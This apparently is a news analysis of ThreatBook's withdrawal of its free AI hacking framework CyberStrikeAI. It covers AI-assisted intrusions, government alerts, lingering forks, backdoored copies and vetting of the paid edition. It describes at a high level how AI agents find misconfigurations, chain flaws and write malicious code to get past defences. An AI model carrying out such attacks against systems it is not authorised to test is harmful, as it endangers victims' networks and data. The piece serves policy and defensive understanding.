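Microsoft said that AI assisted parts of the attack but didn't call it fully autonomous, according to ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026). Microsoft saw similar behavior in seven other intrusions, whose victims included a government body, a national rail operator and two universities. Similar behavior is weaker evidence of CyberStrikeAI's use than a CyberStrikeAI console, since another framework might run the same common tools in much the same order.

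Two government alerts appeared in the week of the withdrawal. Italy's national response team, CSIRT Italia, wrote that AI agents had found faulty settings, combined minor flaws into serious attacks, and written malicious code during the attack to get past defences. The team thought this let even loosely organised attackers work at a scale that once required skilled people. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre said the number of AI agents reachable from the internet had "almost doubled" since October.

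Both alerts covered several frameworks, including ARTEX and PentAGI, so neither shows how much of the activity involved CyberStrikeAI. The Swiss figure counts exposed agents, and honest testers presumably run some of them. Otto (2026) notes in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* that the American, Swiss, Italian and German warnings all describe familiar attacks that have become faster and more widespread.

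### What the withdrawal changed

On 26 November, ThreatBook ended the free version with immediate effect. It said that attackers worldwide were increasingly using AI testing tools, including CyberStrikeAI, and that it had permanently removed the project from GitHub and similar sites. It also told users to question the safety and reliability of any forks.

GitHub had recorded more than 1,300 forks of CyberStrikeAI by 10 October, and The Hacker News found independent copies still online on 30 November. Many forks are unmaintained, but an attacker needs only one that works. People who had already installed CyberStrikeAI could presumably keep using it, since it ran on their own servers and could use models from several companies. New installations may well continue, as The Hacker News reported they did after ARTEX was removed from GitHub.

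The end of official updates may matter more over time. Model providers change how software connects to their models, and the security programs that CyberStrikeAI runs change too, so parts of the framework will gradually stop working without maintenance. Attackers who want to keep using it must repair it themselves, trust a stranger's fork or move to another tool. This should be a nuisance for people with little skill, but a capable group can repair the code, perhaps with an AI model's help, or build a replacement, as the FortiGate attacker did.

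Honest users lose the same updates, along with fixes for security flaws in CyberStrikeAI itself. A testing framework may hold a client's passwords and a map of its network, so an unrepaired flaw could expose the client to attack. A consultancy can buy another product. A school or small charity that relied on the free version may stop testing, though it could switch to another free framework. Attackers can switch just as easily, so the withdrawal probably did limited harm to honest users and brought limited benefit.

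Tampered copies are the most avoidable harm from the withdrawal. Once the official page is gone, a newcomer who searches for CyberStrikeAI finds only other people's versions and has no easy way to tell whether they are safe. An attacker can add a backdoor to a fork and wait for testers to install it. A packaged copy of ARTEX had already turned out to contain a backdoor.

A vendor in ThreatBook's position could reduce this danger by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the last official release. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the files, so users could check a copy before running it. Criminals could use it too, but it would only help them avoid copies that other criminals had altered. The vendor could also keep sending security fixes to known customers for a few months without adding new attack features.

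Outsiders could measure part of the withdrawal's effect by counting new CyberStrikeAI servers each week before and after 26 November, using the label that Team Cymru searched for, and comparing the trend with that of a similar framework that stayed on GitHub. The count would miss operators who changed the label, but the comparison would help separate the withdrawal's effect from the general rise in AI attack tools, which nobody has managed to do for ARTEX.

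### The edition still on sale

ThreatBook still sells the technology. It includes CyberStrikeAI Pro, a closed-source edition with more advanced features, in a service called RedAgents, which it offers "to verified enterprises only". On its home page, ThreatBook promotes RedAgents as a platform on which several AI teams attack at once, but doesn't give any vetting terms.

The company therefore has a commercial reason to end the free version, since some of its users may now pay for the other one. The stated reason may also be true. Kaspersky's account of real attacks had appeared three weeks earlier, and a firm that sells protection against attackers has good reason to stop giving them software. But ThreatBook evidently thinks the technology is safe enough to sell to customers it has checked, so the risk depends largely on how it checks them.

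If "verified" means only that a company exists and has a registration number, the sham companies that bought Brute Ratel might pass, as might the real business that bought Cobalt Strike for Conti. A stronger check would also cover what the customer intends to attack. ThreatBook could require proof that the customer controls each target, as AWS does, and repeat the check whenever the customer adds a target.

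That would be difficult with the product as ThreatBook described it in October. The enterprise edition was to run entirely inside the customer's network and keep its data there, with a full audit trail and permission controls for every agent action. A bank might insist on this to protect confidential information. Its managers could use the controls to supervise their own testers, but ThreatBook might never learn that a customer had attacked someone else. As a compromise, the product could send ThreatBook only the list of targets and a signed record of who approved them.

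Sales abroad may also involve the Chinese government. ThreatBook began a trial in mainland China and planned to expand across Asia and the Pacific in November. If the closed edition contains technology on China's draft export list, ThreatBook may have to register some of those foreign sales under the duty in force since 16 October. The draft's exemption for public code might cover the old CyberStrikeAI but not features found only in the closed edition. Even after registering a sale, ThreatBook would have to find out whether the buyer's stated purpose was genuine.
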